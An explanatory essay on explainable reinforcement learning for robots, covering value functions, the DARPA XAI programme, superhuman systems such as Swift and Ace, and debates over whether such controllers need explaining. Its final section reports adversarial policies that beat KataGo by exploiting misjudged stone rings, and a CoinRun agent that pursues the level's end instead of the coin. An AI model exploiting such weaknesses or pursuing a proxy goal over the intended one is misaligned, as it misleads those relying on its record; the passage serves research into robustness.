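# Explaining deep reinforcement learning policies for robots that match or outperform humans

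## What is a learned control policy, and what counts as explaining it?

A control policy is the rule that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. Engineers traditionally wrote such rules by hand. In deep reinforcement learning, they instead train a neural network by trial and error. The robot, usually simulated at first, moves, a program scores the result with a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring movements more likely. Networks trained this way have beaten the best human players at several games, and some now match or beat people at physical tasks. But nobody can tell why a robot made a particular movement just by reading the network, so researchers in explainable reinforcement learning look for other ways to explain it.

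### States, rewards and values

A toy robot is enough to define the quantities that most of the field's methods use. *Reacher*, an exercise in the reinforcement learning library Gymnasium, simulates an arm with two joints that has to bring its fingertip close to a target. A run lasts 50 steps of 0.02 seconds each, or one second. At each step the policy receives ten numbers: the cosine and sine of each joint angle, the two angular velocities, the target's two coordinates, and the offset between fingertip and target along each axis. It returns two torques, one for each joint, between −1 and 1 newton metre.

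The ten numbers are the state $s_t$ and the two torques are the action $a_t$. The reward at each step is

$$r_t = -\lVert p_{\text{fingertip}} - p_{\text{target}} \rVert - 0.1\,\lVert a_t \rVert^2 .$$

With the fingertip 10 centimetres from the target and torques of 0.5 and −0.5, the reward is −0.10 − 0.05 = −0.15. Full torque at both joints lowers the reward by 0.2, as much as being 20 centimetres from the target. The arm may therefore move gently partly because of the factor 0.1, which a designer chose and which appears nowhere in the network.

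Training aims at the return, the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards counted for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it is worth 0.86 now, and if it arrived two steps later it would be worth 0.84 now. As a rule of thumb, the policy's horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. For the arm, $\gamma = 0.99$ gives a horizon of two seconds, which is longer than the whole run. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the horizon is a fifth of a second, and training might produce an arm that swings hard at the target even though it overshoots half a second later.

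A policy, written $\pi$, can be deterministic, with one action for each state, or it can give a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to every action. Two functions measure how good it is:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s\,\right], \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,\right].$$

$V$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the robot follows the policy. $Q$ is the expected return if the robot first takes a given action $a$ and then follows the policy. As Murphy describes, both can be estimated from rollouts (runs of the policy from start to finish) by starting many runs from $s$ and averaging their returns. For $Q$, the first action in each run is fixed to $a$. If $V$ is −4.0 for some posture of the arm and $Q$ is −4.6 for a hard push at the shoulder, the push has an "advantage", $Q - V$, of −0.6. Several explanation methods use differences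 of this kind to find critical states, where the choice of action strongly affects the return.

Control engineers call the robot and its surroundings the plant and the policy the controller, and they minimise costs instead of maximising rewards.

### A neural network inside a loop

A network of ordinary size for the arm might have ten inputs, two layers of 64 units and two outputs. It would have 4,994 adjustable numbers, called parameters, and would use nearly all of them to compute each torque. In *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022) consider it intractable to explain a whole network by tracking each parameter. Networks that work from camera images are far larger.

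Continuous outputs make a further difference. For a video game with a fixed set of moves, engineers can train what Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe as a deep Q-network, which outputs a value of $Q$ for every possible move, and the program plays the highest. Anyone can look up the runner-up and see by how much it lost. Torques have no such list, because there are infinitely many pairs of them. Robot control therefore mostly relies on methods that adjust the policy directly, often with two networks: an actor that outputs the torques and a critic that estimates their value. For a deterministic actor $\mu_\phi$ with parameters $\phi$, Qing and colleagues give the update direction as

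$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\phi(s)} \; \nabla_\phi\, \mu_\phi(s) \,\right].$$

The left-hand factor measures how the expected return changes with the torques, and the right-hand factor measures how the torques change with the parameters. Each update moves the torques slightly towards values where the critic's estimate of the return is higher.

A person who asks "why this torque rather than another?" therefore has to name the other torque. An engineer who has kept the critic can then compare $Q$ for the two torques. But the robot needs only the actor to move, so the critic may be discarded after training, and some algorithms train a critic that estimates only $V$. Even if the critic is kept, its values are estimates, and they are probably poor for torques that the policy rarely tried.

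Then there is the loop. An image classifier's answer has no effect on the next picture it receives. The arm's torques change the angles and velocities that the network receives 0.02 seconds later. The probability of a whole run $\tau$ shows how the two sides interlock:

$$p(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The network determines the factors $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, and physics determines the rest. Even a perfect explanation of the network's response at step 30 would not explain how the arm came to be in its posture at that step.

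The inputs also overlap. The arm's ten numbers contain only six independent quantities (two angles, two velocities, and two target coordinates). The fingertip's offset from the target, for example, can be calculated from the others. Attribution methods, which score how much each input contributed to an output, may therefore have to divide credit between numbers that contain the same information.

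A real robot's sensors seldom reveal the full state. In Murphy's example, the same image of a door could come from many places in a building, each requiring a different action. Designers often give the policy a memory to deal with this, and then something the camera recorded much earlier may cause a movement.

### Learning from reward and learning from demonstrations

Not every learned policy comes from reinforcement learning. In imitation learning, or behaviour cloning, engineers collect recordings of people or other controllers doing a task and train the network to reproduce the recorded actions. *RL²-VLA* (2026) sets the two objectives side by side. Given a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of observations $o$, written instructions $\ell$ and short sequences of actions, imitation solves

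$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\,\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, \ell_t)\,\right],$$

whereas reinforcement learning maximises the expected return, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1} r_t\right]$. The small subscripts matter most here. Imitation averages over recorded data, and reinforcement learning averages over the situations that the policy's own actions bring about.

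The distinction matters because of vision-language-action models, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. These models are now prominent in robotics research, and most learn mainly by imitation. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) calls behaviour cloning the dominant paradigm, and *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) finds that most such models learn from sets of images, language and actions, with reinforcement learning used for fine-tuning or low-level control. Imitation alone tends to accumulate errors (*VLA-RFT*, 2025), because a small deviation from the demonstrations puts the robot in a situation they never covered. Developers therefore increasingly add a final stage of reinforcement learning, which makes the distinction less clear. *WISE* (2026) credits recent methods of this sort with substantial gains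 over imitation.

The correct explanation of a policy's behaviour depends on how the policy was trained. Suppose a robot arm reaches around the left side of a cup. If the policy was cloned from demonstrations, it may go left because the demonstrators did, and the evidence is in the dataset. If it learned from reward, going left probably led to more reward during training, and the reward formula and simulator are the places to check. Pure cloning doesn't use a reward, so anyone applying a method based on $V$ or $Q$ to a cloned policy must first define one. The imitation objective also doesn't favour doing better than the demonstrators, which is one reason claims of superhuman control usually concern reinforcement learning.

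### What question does an explanation answer?

Researchers in this field have not agreed on a definition of an explanation. Qing and colleagues report that some measure explainability by how well a person understands a decision, and others by how consistently a person can predict what the model will do. Prediction is easier to test, but it is a weak requirement, because a person can predict that a robot arm will go to its target without knowing what drives it there. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a draft standard for transparent autonomous systems, gives a stricter definition, under which the information must be honest, relevant to the causes of the behaviour, and meaningful to the person receiving it.

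Sorting explanations by the question they answer is more practical. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers this way, according to whether they explain a single action, a sequence of events, or the whole policy. The table applies these three categories to the two-joint arm.

| Question about the arm | Target | Works | Main ways of answering, with number of works |
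|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the elbow turn back just now? | Action | 90 | Which inputs mattered (54); what the action was expected to lead to (31) |
| Why did the fingertip overshoot in this run? | Sequence | 13 | Comparison with an alternative run (6); the moments or actions that mattered most (4) |
| How does the arm approach targets in general? | Policy | 176 | Readable policies (88); readable descriptions of the task (49); summaries of behaviour (29) |

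We can explain a single action by the inputs that led to it or by the reward expected to follow. For example, a robot's elbow might have turned back "because the target was on the left" or "because that brings the fingertip closer with little effort." Both explanations can be true of the same torque.

Saulières collected papers only up to 2024, listed some works under more than one target, and included about 30 under the policy heading that had another main aim, such as faster learning. These caveats don't explain the gap between 176 and 13. Saulières suspects that the field took its habits from work on explaining classifiers, which explains either a single decision or the whole model. Those habits suit robots poorly, because a collision is a sequence of events.

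Other surveys divide the field differently. Cheng and colleagues include a category for methods that trace behaviour to particular training data. These methods address how the policy came to be the way it is, which may well be the most useful question to ask about a cloned policy.

There is also the matter of where the explanation comes from. A readable policy needs no separate explanation, because a person can follow its form. For one joint of the arm it might be

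$$\text{torque} = 2 \times (\text{desired angle} - \text{actual angle}) - 0.5 \times \text{angular velocity},$$

and a reader can see at once that a larger first number makes the joint stiffer. Small decision trees work too. Readability wears off with size, however: Saulières notes one approach that writes policies as logical clauses and needs so many of them that they become hard to interpret.

A post hoc explanation is made after training, for a policy that cannot be read directly. It can be wrong about the network, so its faithfulness (how far it reflects what actually produced the behaviour) needs testing. A surrogate is a readable policy trained to imitate a network. While the network controls the motors, the surrogate is a post hoc explanation and may disagree with the network. If engineers let the surrogate control the motors instead, the explanation is the policy itself, but the robot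 may not perform as well.

### Who is asking?

An engineer who asks why a robot arm overshot wants to fix the problem. They have the network, the simulator and the training logs, can rerun the episode with one input changed, and will accept a technical answer. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2021) distinguishes developers, who prefer fine detail about a model's internal functioning, from lay users, who may be content with something much simpler.

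Operators and other users have to decide what to expect from the robot. Winfield and colleagues give the example of a care robot whose user might ask why it did something, or what it would do if the user fell down. Nobody can answer the second question from a log, because the fall has not happened. Somebody has to run the policy on the imagined situation or describe how the policy behaves in general. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) also argues for explaining both past decisions and possible future ones, including what would prevent the robot from acting.

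Most of this serves bystanders poorly. Post hoc explanations depend on having access to the robot afterwards, and *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (2023) observes that someone who merely passes a robot on the pavement does not have it. A signal during the encounter helps such a person, starting with one that identifies the robot as a robot.

Accident investigators need the events leading up to the accident and, ideally, a record of the robot's internal decision process. They are asking about a sequence, the target of 13 works. Regulators and safety certifiers mostly ask their questions before anything has gone wrong. They want evidence of how the policy behaves across all the conditions it will meet, and Winfield and colleagues think that for learning systems they should also see what the training data contains and where it came from. Lawyers and expert witnesses become involved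 later and rely largely on what the other groups have found.

Researchers seldom test their explanations with any of these people. Of the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely within the field, 55 include a user study.

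## How did superhuman performance lead to demands for explanation?

By the mid-1970s, researchers were already building programs that could explain their conclusions. These programs drew logical inferences from symbols that people could more or less read, so they could list their steps as the start of an explanation. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning has no such steps to list. In the 2010s, these networks also began to beat the best human players. The demand for explanation came mostly from their opacity, but it is easy to attribute it to their superhuman play because the two arrived together.

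When IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov found some of its play so unlike a computer's that he demanded the logs. IBM later published them. They showed which continuations Deep Blue had considered and how it had scored each one, which went a long way towards meeting the demand for an explanation.

### Games, 2013 to 2019

In 2013 researchers at the London company DeepMind trained deep Q-networks to play seven Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. The networks beat an expert human player at three of them. A larger study in *Nature* in 2015 covered 49 games and compared the networks with a professional games tester. On a scale where random play scores 0% and the tester scores 100%, the networks passed 75% on 29 games. They exceeded 1,000% on Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, and got 0% on Montezuma's Revenge,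 where the player has to climb, jump and dodge for a long time before scoring anything.

In *Graying the Black Box* (February 2016), Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor examined such networks in order to interpret, debug and improve them. They recorded the activations of a network's last hidden layer over many game screens and plotted them on a two-dimensional map, with similar activations close together. Then they coloured the map by the network's value estimates and by features of the game, and worked out what the screens in each cluster had in common. Two of their three games were Seaquest and Pac-Man, at which the 2015 networks had reached only about 25% and 13% of the tester's level, so superhuman play is very unlikely to have been the reason for the study.

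A month later DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game looked so odd that commentators wondered whether it was a mistake. DeepMind's engineers could check how unusual the move was using a network they had trained on human games, which put the chance of a person playing there at about 1 in 10,000. But a Go player who wanted to know the move's purpose had to work it out from the board.

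The less famous fourth game, which Lee won, made a better case for explanation. According to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, AlphaGo made its mistake at move 79, when its value network still estimated its chance of winning at around 70%. That estimate didn't collapse until around move 87, so an engineer watching it would have had no earlier warning that the game was going wrong.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, without using human games. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess program, it won 155 games and lost 6. Grandmasters studied its games for ideas. Nobody could explain its moves as imitation of human players, which had still been a possible explanation for AlphaGo's moves.

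In 2019 DeepMind moved on to StarCraft II, a video game in which players command armies in real time. Its system, AlphaStar, learned first by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning, and ended up ranked above 99.8% of active players. Viewers of an early exhibition had objected that it clicked with inhuman speed and precision and could see more of the map at once than a person can. DeepMind limited AlphaStar's clicking and its view of the map in the published version. Similar objections apply to the motors and sensors of robots.

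In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2018), Greydanus, Koul and colleagues blurred small patches of the screen and measured how much the network's output changed. They asked, among other things, whether an agent that plays well does so for the right reasons, which can't be determined from a high score. They also tested the resulting images on people. The group worked at Oregon State University, which had a team in a large American research programme on explainable AI.

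### What DARPA asked for

DARPA, the US military's research agency, issued its call for proposals in August 2016, five months after AlphaGo's match. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016) describes the problem as, to some extent, "the result of AI's success". The success was that learned models coped with a messy world in which older logical systems had proved expensive and brittle. The more opaque methods it lists include deep networks, support vector machines and random forests (large collections of decision trees). The introduction doesn't mention Go or any other contest between AI and people.

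DARPA wanted working systems, each with an explainable model and an interface through which a user could question it. Bidders could modify deep networks to learn more recognisable features, train a more readable kind of model, or infer an approximate model by experimenting on an opaque one from outside. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016), DARPA's set of answers for bidders, describes the intended user as an expert in the task but not in machine learning, such as an intelligence analyst or the test operator of an autonomous vehicle.

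Half of the programme concerned the analysis of intelligence data, and the other half concerned policies for simulated autonomous systems, ideally ones learned by reinforcement. DARPA included these policies because test operators would have to decide how and when to use a new system, often on missions and in conditions that its designers had not planned for. That reason applies equally to a drone that flies worse than a human pilot. DARPA also said it preferred explanations of high-level decisions to explanations of low-level motor control. An operator has little use for an explanation of one rotor's speed, but this preference left out the motor commands that many robot policies produce.

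*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes a programme that began work in May 2017 with 11 teams building explainable systems. Six of the teams worked on autonomy, and three of those six also worked on data analysis. The team led by the University of California, Berkeley, worked on driving and on StarCraft II. Charles River Analytics added and removed concepts that people recognise, to see how each affected a network's behaviour. Another team worked on the psychology of explanation. In the evaluations, people would do a task with full explanations, with partial ones and with none, and also with a conventional opaque system.

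Gunning and Aha list what a user should be able to find out, including why the system did not do something else, when it will fail and how to correct an error. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) sets out the theory behind the evaluation, which was that explanations improve a user's mental model of the system and the user's performance, and that appropriate trust follows, which can mean less trust if the system warrants less.

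DARPA also assumed that accurate models tend to be hard to explain. Gunning and Aha illustrate this with a chart in which deep learning has the highest performance and the lowest explainability, and decision trees the reverse. They call the chart "notional" because it is based on expectation rather than measurements.

DARPA's programme ran until 2021. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) credits it with a surge of research into making AI decisions more transparent. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) is more critical, citing studies showing that explanation methods have mostly helped developers with debugging, although DARPA meant them for end users. This may be less of a problem in robotics, where developers are usually the people with access to the network.

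### How much of a robot's win is learned?

Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) point out in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* that the victories at Atari, Go, chess, StarCraft and other games came mainly in simulations and board games, where a policy can train in an exact copy of the test. A robot has no such copy, and its results also depend on its body and sensors.

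The drone Swift raced three human champions over three laps of a 75-metre course with seven gates. The pilots had a week to practise. Swift won 15 of 25 races, including more than half of its races against each pilot, and set the fastest time, 17.47 seconds, compared with 17.96 for the best human run. It lost four races by hitting the opponent, four by hitting a gate and two by being slower.

One part of Swift, a small network with two layers of 128 units, was trained with reinforcement learning. It turned an estimate of the drone's position and motion into commands for thrust and rotation. The reward favoured making progress towards the next gate and keeping it in the camera's view. A separate network detected the gates, and more conventional software combined the detections with motion-sensor data to produce the estimate.

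All the drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion, which removes the most obvious hardware advantage, but their sensing differed. Swift's delay from sensor to command was 40 milliseconds, against an average of 220 for expert pilots, and it could use an onboard motion sensor while the pilots had only video. The pilots' cameras, however, refreshed four times as often as Swift's. Swift left the podium 120 milliseconds earlier on average, which is not negligible compared with its half-second margin in best time, but it was also faster through tight turns. No traditional controller came close to its lap times, even with highly accurate position data from an external tracking system, so the learned policy contributed to its speed.

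Kaufmann and colleagues hypothesise that Swift turned more tightly than human pilots because its training optimised over a longer timescale, while pilots plan at most about one gate ahead. They can explain another habit with more confidence because it follows from Swift's design alone. Swift had no information about its opponent, so it did not slow down to protect a lead.

In April 2025, Sony AI, the Sony research division that built the table tennis robot Ace, tested it against five elite players, who trained for an average of 20 hours a week, and two professionals. Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026) reports that Ace won three of its five matches against the elite players and lost both against the professionals, winning one game across those two matches. *Nature* published the results in April 2026. Sony AI (2026) announced that Ace had also beaten one of two professionals in December 2025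 and had won at least once against each of three others in March 2026.

Ace now plays at a professional level, but some people still beat it. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that from February to April 2026, Ace won at least one match against seven of eight professionals. Four of the eight played it only in internal tests without external umpires. In umpired matches against the other four, Ace won every match against Miyuu Kihara and Miu Hirano, half of those against one male professional and a third of those against another. Hirano, a former world number five, thought Ace might reach the top ten among women and about 50th among men.

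Ace has an even larger advantage in reaction time than Swift. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) gives an end-to-end delay of 20.2 milliseconds, against roughly 230 for elite players. Nine cameras track the ball, and three further camera systems measure its spin. Sony AI designed the eight-jointed arm for this one sport. Ace learned its policy for rallies through reinforcement learning in simulation, but the engineers found its serves by searching through many possible motions. Ace scored 16 points directly from serves against the elite players, who together scored eight that way, so some of its points did not come from the learned policy.

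Between the 2025 and 2026 matches, Sony AI enlarged the policy network, retrained it on stronger players' shots, corrected the simulator, fitted more powerful motors and removed over four kilograms from the robot. Because these changes were made together, it's impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from learning and how much from hardware. The newer policy also takes an instruction about where to aim and which spin to use. Sony AI varies that instruction during a match to make Ace less predictable, so the reason a shot went left may be the instruction rather than anything in the network.

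Humanoid robots have since beaten human running records. In April 2026, a robot from the Chinese company Honor, navigating on its own, won a half-marathon in Beijing in 50:26, compared with the human record of 57:20. In August, another robot, Tiangong Ultra, ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds at the opening of the World Humanoid Robot Games (Xinhua, *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing*, 2026). It ran even faster in the heats. The times below come from a *Beijing News* report by 孙, 李 and colleagues (2026), *机器人中短跑成绩一年内全面超越人类，背后发生了什么？*.

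| Distance | Winning robot, 2025 | Fastest robot by 23 August 2026 | Human record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 21.50 s | 9.32 s | 9.58 s |
| 400 m | 1 min 28.03 s | 38.15 s | 43.03 s |
| 1500 m | 6 min 34.40 s | 2 min 21.64 s | 3 min 26.00 s |

Euronews' *Chinese humanoid robot beats Bolt's 100-metre world record time* (2026) quotes the organisers as saying that the robots had become twice as fast in a year. Over 1500 metres, they were closer to three times as fast. One engineer told 孙 and colleagues that Tiangong Ultra's joints can produce enough torque for a small electric car, and also credited its large battery and a switch from following the lane markings to navigating by a map. A smaller robot from the same centre gained power, better cooling and a lighter body in the month before the games. Another engineer pointed to learning algorithms and new training methods. Neither engineer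 said how much of the running came from reinforcement learning.

These times are the clearest superhuman results in robotics, but they are probably the weakest argument for explanation, because a robot's time over 100 metres depends on its motors at least as much as on its decisions. Cars have been faster than sprinters for more than a century, and people accepted them without needing an explanation of their behaviour.

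### The reasons researchers gave

Kaufmann and colleagues, who built Swift, discuss its inability to recover from a crash and its sensitivity to changes in lighting, but they do not list opacity among its limitations. They propose training it in more varied conditions to reduce the sensitivity to lighting.

Sony AI's engineers had a more obvious use for an explanation. Ace tends to hit the ball sooner after the bounce than people do, even when stepping back would improve the shot. Peter Dürr, who leads the project, said the habit "just emerged" from training and that the team doesn't particularly like it. Their motive was debugging, as it was for Zahavy and colleagues in 2016, and it would apply to a mediocre robot too. Sony AI solved another problem without examining the network's internals. When the team played harder smashes, they found that real balls dropped later than their physics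 model predicted, because the model overestimated air drag.

Research on explaining robot policies sometimes starts from superhuman play. Kim and Choi (2023), in *Explaining the Decisions of Deep Policy Networks for Robotic Manipulations*, first note that deep policies have outperformed people at board games and video games, which shows that the method is powerful. But they base their case for explanation on reliability and safety. They argue that a network nobody can inspect often leads to low reliability and disruptive actions once a robot is in use, and that demand for reliable robots is growing. Their own robot arms reached for targets, put pegs into holes and opened doors, which people do easily.

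DARPA sought explanations so that people could trust systems they had to rely on but did not build. Accountability comes up more in work on standards and law. The draft standard by Winfield and colleagues covers autonomous systems in general, including care robots that are not superhuman. European law on the subject predates the game-playing networks and robots described here. A 1995 data protection directive gave people a right to learn the logic behind certain automated decisions about them.

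One motive, learning from the machine, does depend on it being better than people. After watching one of Ace's shots, the former Olympic player Kinjiro Nakamura said he had never thought it possible and now believed that people could do it too. Hirano found parts of Ace's style worth learning from. She noticed that it moves early, stops and only then hits, which makes the direction of the ball hard to predict. She could see this without any explanation of the network, although she also said she had no idea what the robot was thinking. Ace probably moves this way because of its reward, since before these matches Sony AI had added a term that encouraged the policy to anticipate the ball and move into position in advance.

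Superhuman performance also makes mistakes harder to recognise. When a weak robot does something odd, an expert can usually assume it is an error. Commentators who assumed this about AlphaGo's move 37 were wrong, and after that experts could no longer tell from their own surprise whether a strong policy had found something new or had failed.

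## Does a controller that outperforms people still need explaining?

AlphaGo's move 37 suggests a general argument for explaining machines that outperform people:

1. Anyone responsible for a controller must be able to tell its mistakes from its good actions.
2. While people are better at the task, an expert can do this by comparing each action with what they would have done.
3. Once the controller is better, an unusual action may be a mistake or an insight, and the comparison no longer shows which.
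4. An explanation of the action would show which.
5. Therefore a controller that outperforms people needs explaining, and needs it more than a weaker one did.

An expert's surprise becomes a less reliable sign of a mistake as the controller improves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert finds 90% of a controller's mistakes odd, and also 5% of its good actions. If one action in five is a mistake, an odd action has an 82% chance of being a mistake. If one in a thousand is, the chance falls to under 2%, even though the expert is just as skilled. An expert who overrode every odd action of the better controller would override more than 50 good actions for each mistake they caught.

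Doctors face the same problem. In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch argue that once AI systems are more accurate than doctors, doctors will have at least a provisional duty to follow their verdicts, even though the systems will often be black boxes.

The argument is weaker for mistakes that anyone can see, such as a drone hitting a gate. It is strongest for actions whose consequences arrive late, or where nobody knows how the alternative would have turned out. Experts can also catch up by watching. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researcher Marc Lanctot points to a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, which found that the creative moves of superhuman programs had helped people get better at Go. But Go players had years of harmless games to study, unlike someone investigating a crash.

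### Is a good test record enough?

Critics of this argument deny that anyone has to judge a controller's individual actions if its overall record is good. Some point to medicine, where doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without a settled account of why it works. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they expected that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it did not. On this view, regulators should restrict a system to the tasks on which trials have shown it to be accurate, and choosing a less accurate system because people can follow its reasoning would harm patients. Cynthia Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*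 (2018), denies that models people can understand have to be less accurate.

The medical examples are less convincing for robots. People accept unexplained drugs because biologists know so little about the causes, but they expect a structural engineer to explain why a bridge will stand. A robot arm is closer to a bridge than to a drug, since its masses, joints and motors follow mechanics that engineers know well. The critics can answer that mechanics explains only what a torque does, not why the network outputs it. Engineers also get the mechanics wrong sometimes, as Sony AI did with the air drag on table tennis balls. Where nobody can model the relevant causes, trials remain the best evidence.

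However, a trial is evidence of a controller's performance only in conditions like those tested. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote lists relying on a system's proven reliability as an alternative to explaining it, but considers opacity a problem when it could stop the system from working in new settings or stop doctors and machines from making good decisions together. Robots encounter new settings more often than most medical software does, because their own movements take them there.

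### Do people explain themselves any better?

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) suspect that critics of opaque machines overestimate how transparent people are. People can invent reasons for their decisions afterwards, and they are often mistaken about what moved them. The paper therefore argues that explanations of machines should resemble the ones people give each other. Someone who asks why Mary stayed in on Saturday wants to hear that she is saving for a house, not a description of her brain. Zerilli and colleagues object to a 2018 report in which a UK House of Lords committee called it unacceptable to deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could generate a full explanation of its decisions.

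Zerilli and colleagues mostly discuss bail, loans and similar decisions, but physical skill fits their argument even better. A table tennis player can explain why they chose a cautious serve, but probably not why their wrist turned by a particular angle. According to Young (2022), Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people demand more from algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand human decisions. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, warns that requiring full transparency from AI before trusting its results in science may be too demanding.

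Hill (2024), in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people are opaque but thinks their opacity is less dangerous, because it is much the same in everyone and has changed little over a long time. AI systems differ from each other, change quickly and may fail in ways that no person would. A flight school knows roughly how a new pilot will go wrong, because other pilots have become tired or distracted before, but nobody has comparable experience with a newly trained network. Hill concedes that the difference might disappear if there were only one kind of opaque AI, it changed slowly, and people had observed it for a long time. A robot policy that stayed fixed through years of wide use could perhaps be treated as people are. But Sony AI retrained Ace within a year, and each time a policy is retrained, people have to start observing it again.

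Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, add that people are more responsible for the machines they design than for other people's brains, and can inspect and change the machines more easily. They cite Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed in 2018, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor gave the wrong angle for the aircraft, and an automatic system pushed the nose down. "The system believed that the nose was too high" is the kind of explanation Zerilli and colleagues prefer, but it leaves out the system's reliance on one sensor, which engineers had to repair. Engineers had written the system's rules by hand, so others could discover this reliance by reading the design. A learned policy might rely just as heavily on one sensor without its design showing it.

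### Is explanation the right means?

Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that "interpretability" has no precise meaning for algorithms, and that people often want it as a means to something else, such as justification or freedom from discrimination. Treating it as the goal makes them overlook other means. If the goal is to keep people near a robot arm from getting hurt, for example, a fence or a weaker motor could achieve that without anyone looking inside the network. Krishnan also distinguishes what causes an output from what justifies it. Pedeferri (2021) summarises the point by comparing tracing a path through a network to answering "why did you say that?" with an account of your firing neurons.

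A fence works when engineers know which harm they want to prevent. To find out why a robot failed and repair it, they need the causal path, even though that path justifies nothing. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for giving up on interpretability.

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that a person can use an explanation to accept or reject a decision only if they already know which considerations are acceptable. But in that case, Robbins argues, a programmer could write those considerations into an ordinary program, and nobody would need machine learning.

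This is less convincing for robots, because people can recognise many bad reasons without a full list of good ones. An engineer who can't write down how to fly through a gate at racing speed still knows that the colour of the spectators' clothes should make no difference. Robbins's catch is harder to answer when the reason is new. If an explanation traced one of Ace's odd strokes to a detail of the ball's spin that no coach had ever considered, a coach couldn't approve or reject it on sight. Robbins grants that such an explanation would still suggest something to test. This seems to be the most that the argument for explanation can claim, since an explanation often won't show whether an unusual action was a mistake or an insight.

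Robbins also thinks that the need for an explanation depends on how much harm a decision could do, regardless of who or what makes it, and a Go move hurts nobody. By the same reasoning, a slow and clumsy robot that hands scalpels to a surgeon needs explaining more than Ace does. A good record doesn't remove the need either. Robbins imagines the best heart surgeon in the world leaving a sponge inside a patient. A nurse who asked why would hardly accept the surgeon's skill as an answer.

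### How strong agents fail

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any person. The attacker beat KataGo in about 97% of their games, even though it was bad at Go. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that amateurs easily beat such attackers. The attacker won by getting KataGo to misjudge groups of stones that formed a ring. One of the researchers learned to use this strategy without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs.

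*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. For the first, KataGo's developers had added examples of the losing positions to its training, and it no longer lost to the original attacker. After some further training, the attacker again won about nine games in ten. That training used less than a tenth of the computing that had gone into the defence. New attackers could also beat a program trained through nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, and one built on a different type of network.

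These results are awkward for both sides. KataGo's record in ordinary play gave no hint of the weakness, so anyone relying on that record would have been misled. But another program found the weakness by searching, not by explaining KataGo's moves. People then understood it well enough to teach beginners to defend against it, but still couldn't train it out of the network. The case supports Hill, since people easily avoid the mistake. Its relevance to robots is limited because few of them face an opponent who searches for their weaknesses, although a table tennis robot does.

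In 2022 Langosco and colleagues demonstrated a failure that does not depend on an opponent. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent remained skilful in the new levels but did not pursue the intended goal.

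A short calculation shows why more testing of the same kind would not have helped. Let $R$ be the reward for reaching the coin and $R'$ a reward for reaching the right-hand end. If the two are equal for every run $\tau$ that can occur in the training levels, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\left[R(\tau)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\left[R'(\tau)\right]$$

for every policy. Neither training nor any number of tests on similar levels can separate a policy that goes for coins from one that just goes right. An engineer who erased the coin from the picture and saw the same movements would have known that something was wrong. Moving the coin is just as easy, of course, but somebody has to think of it.

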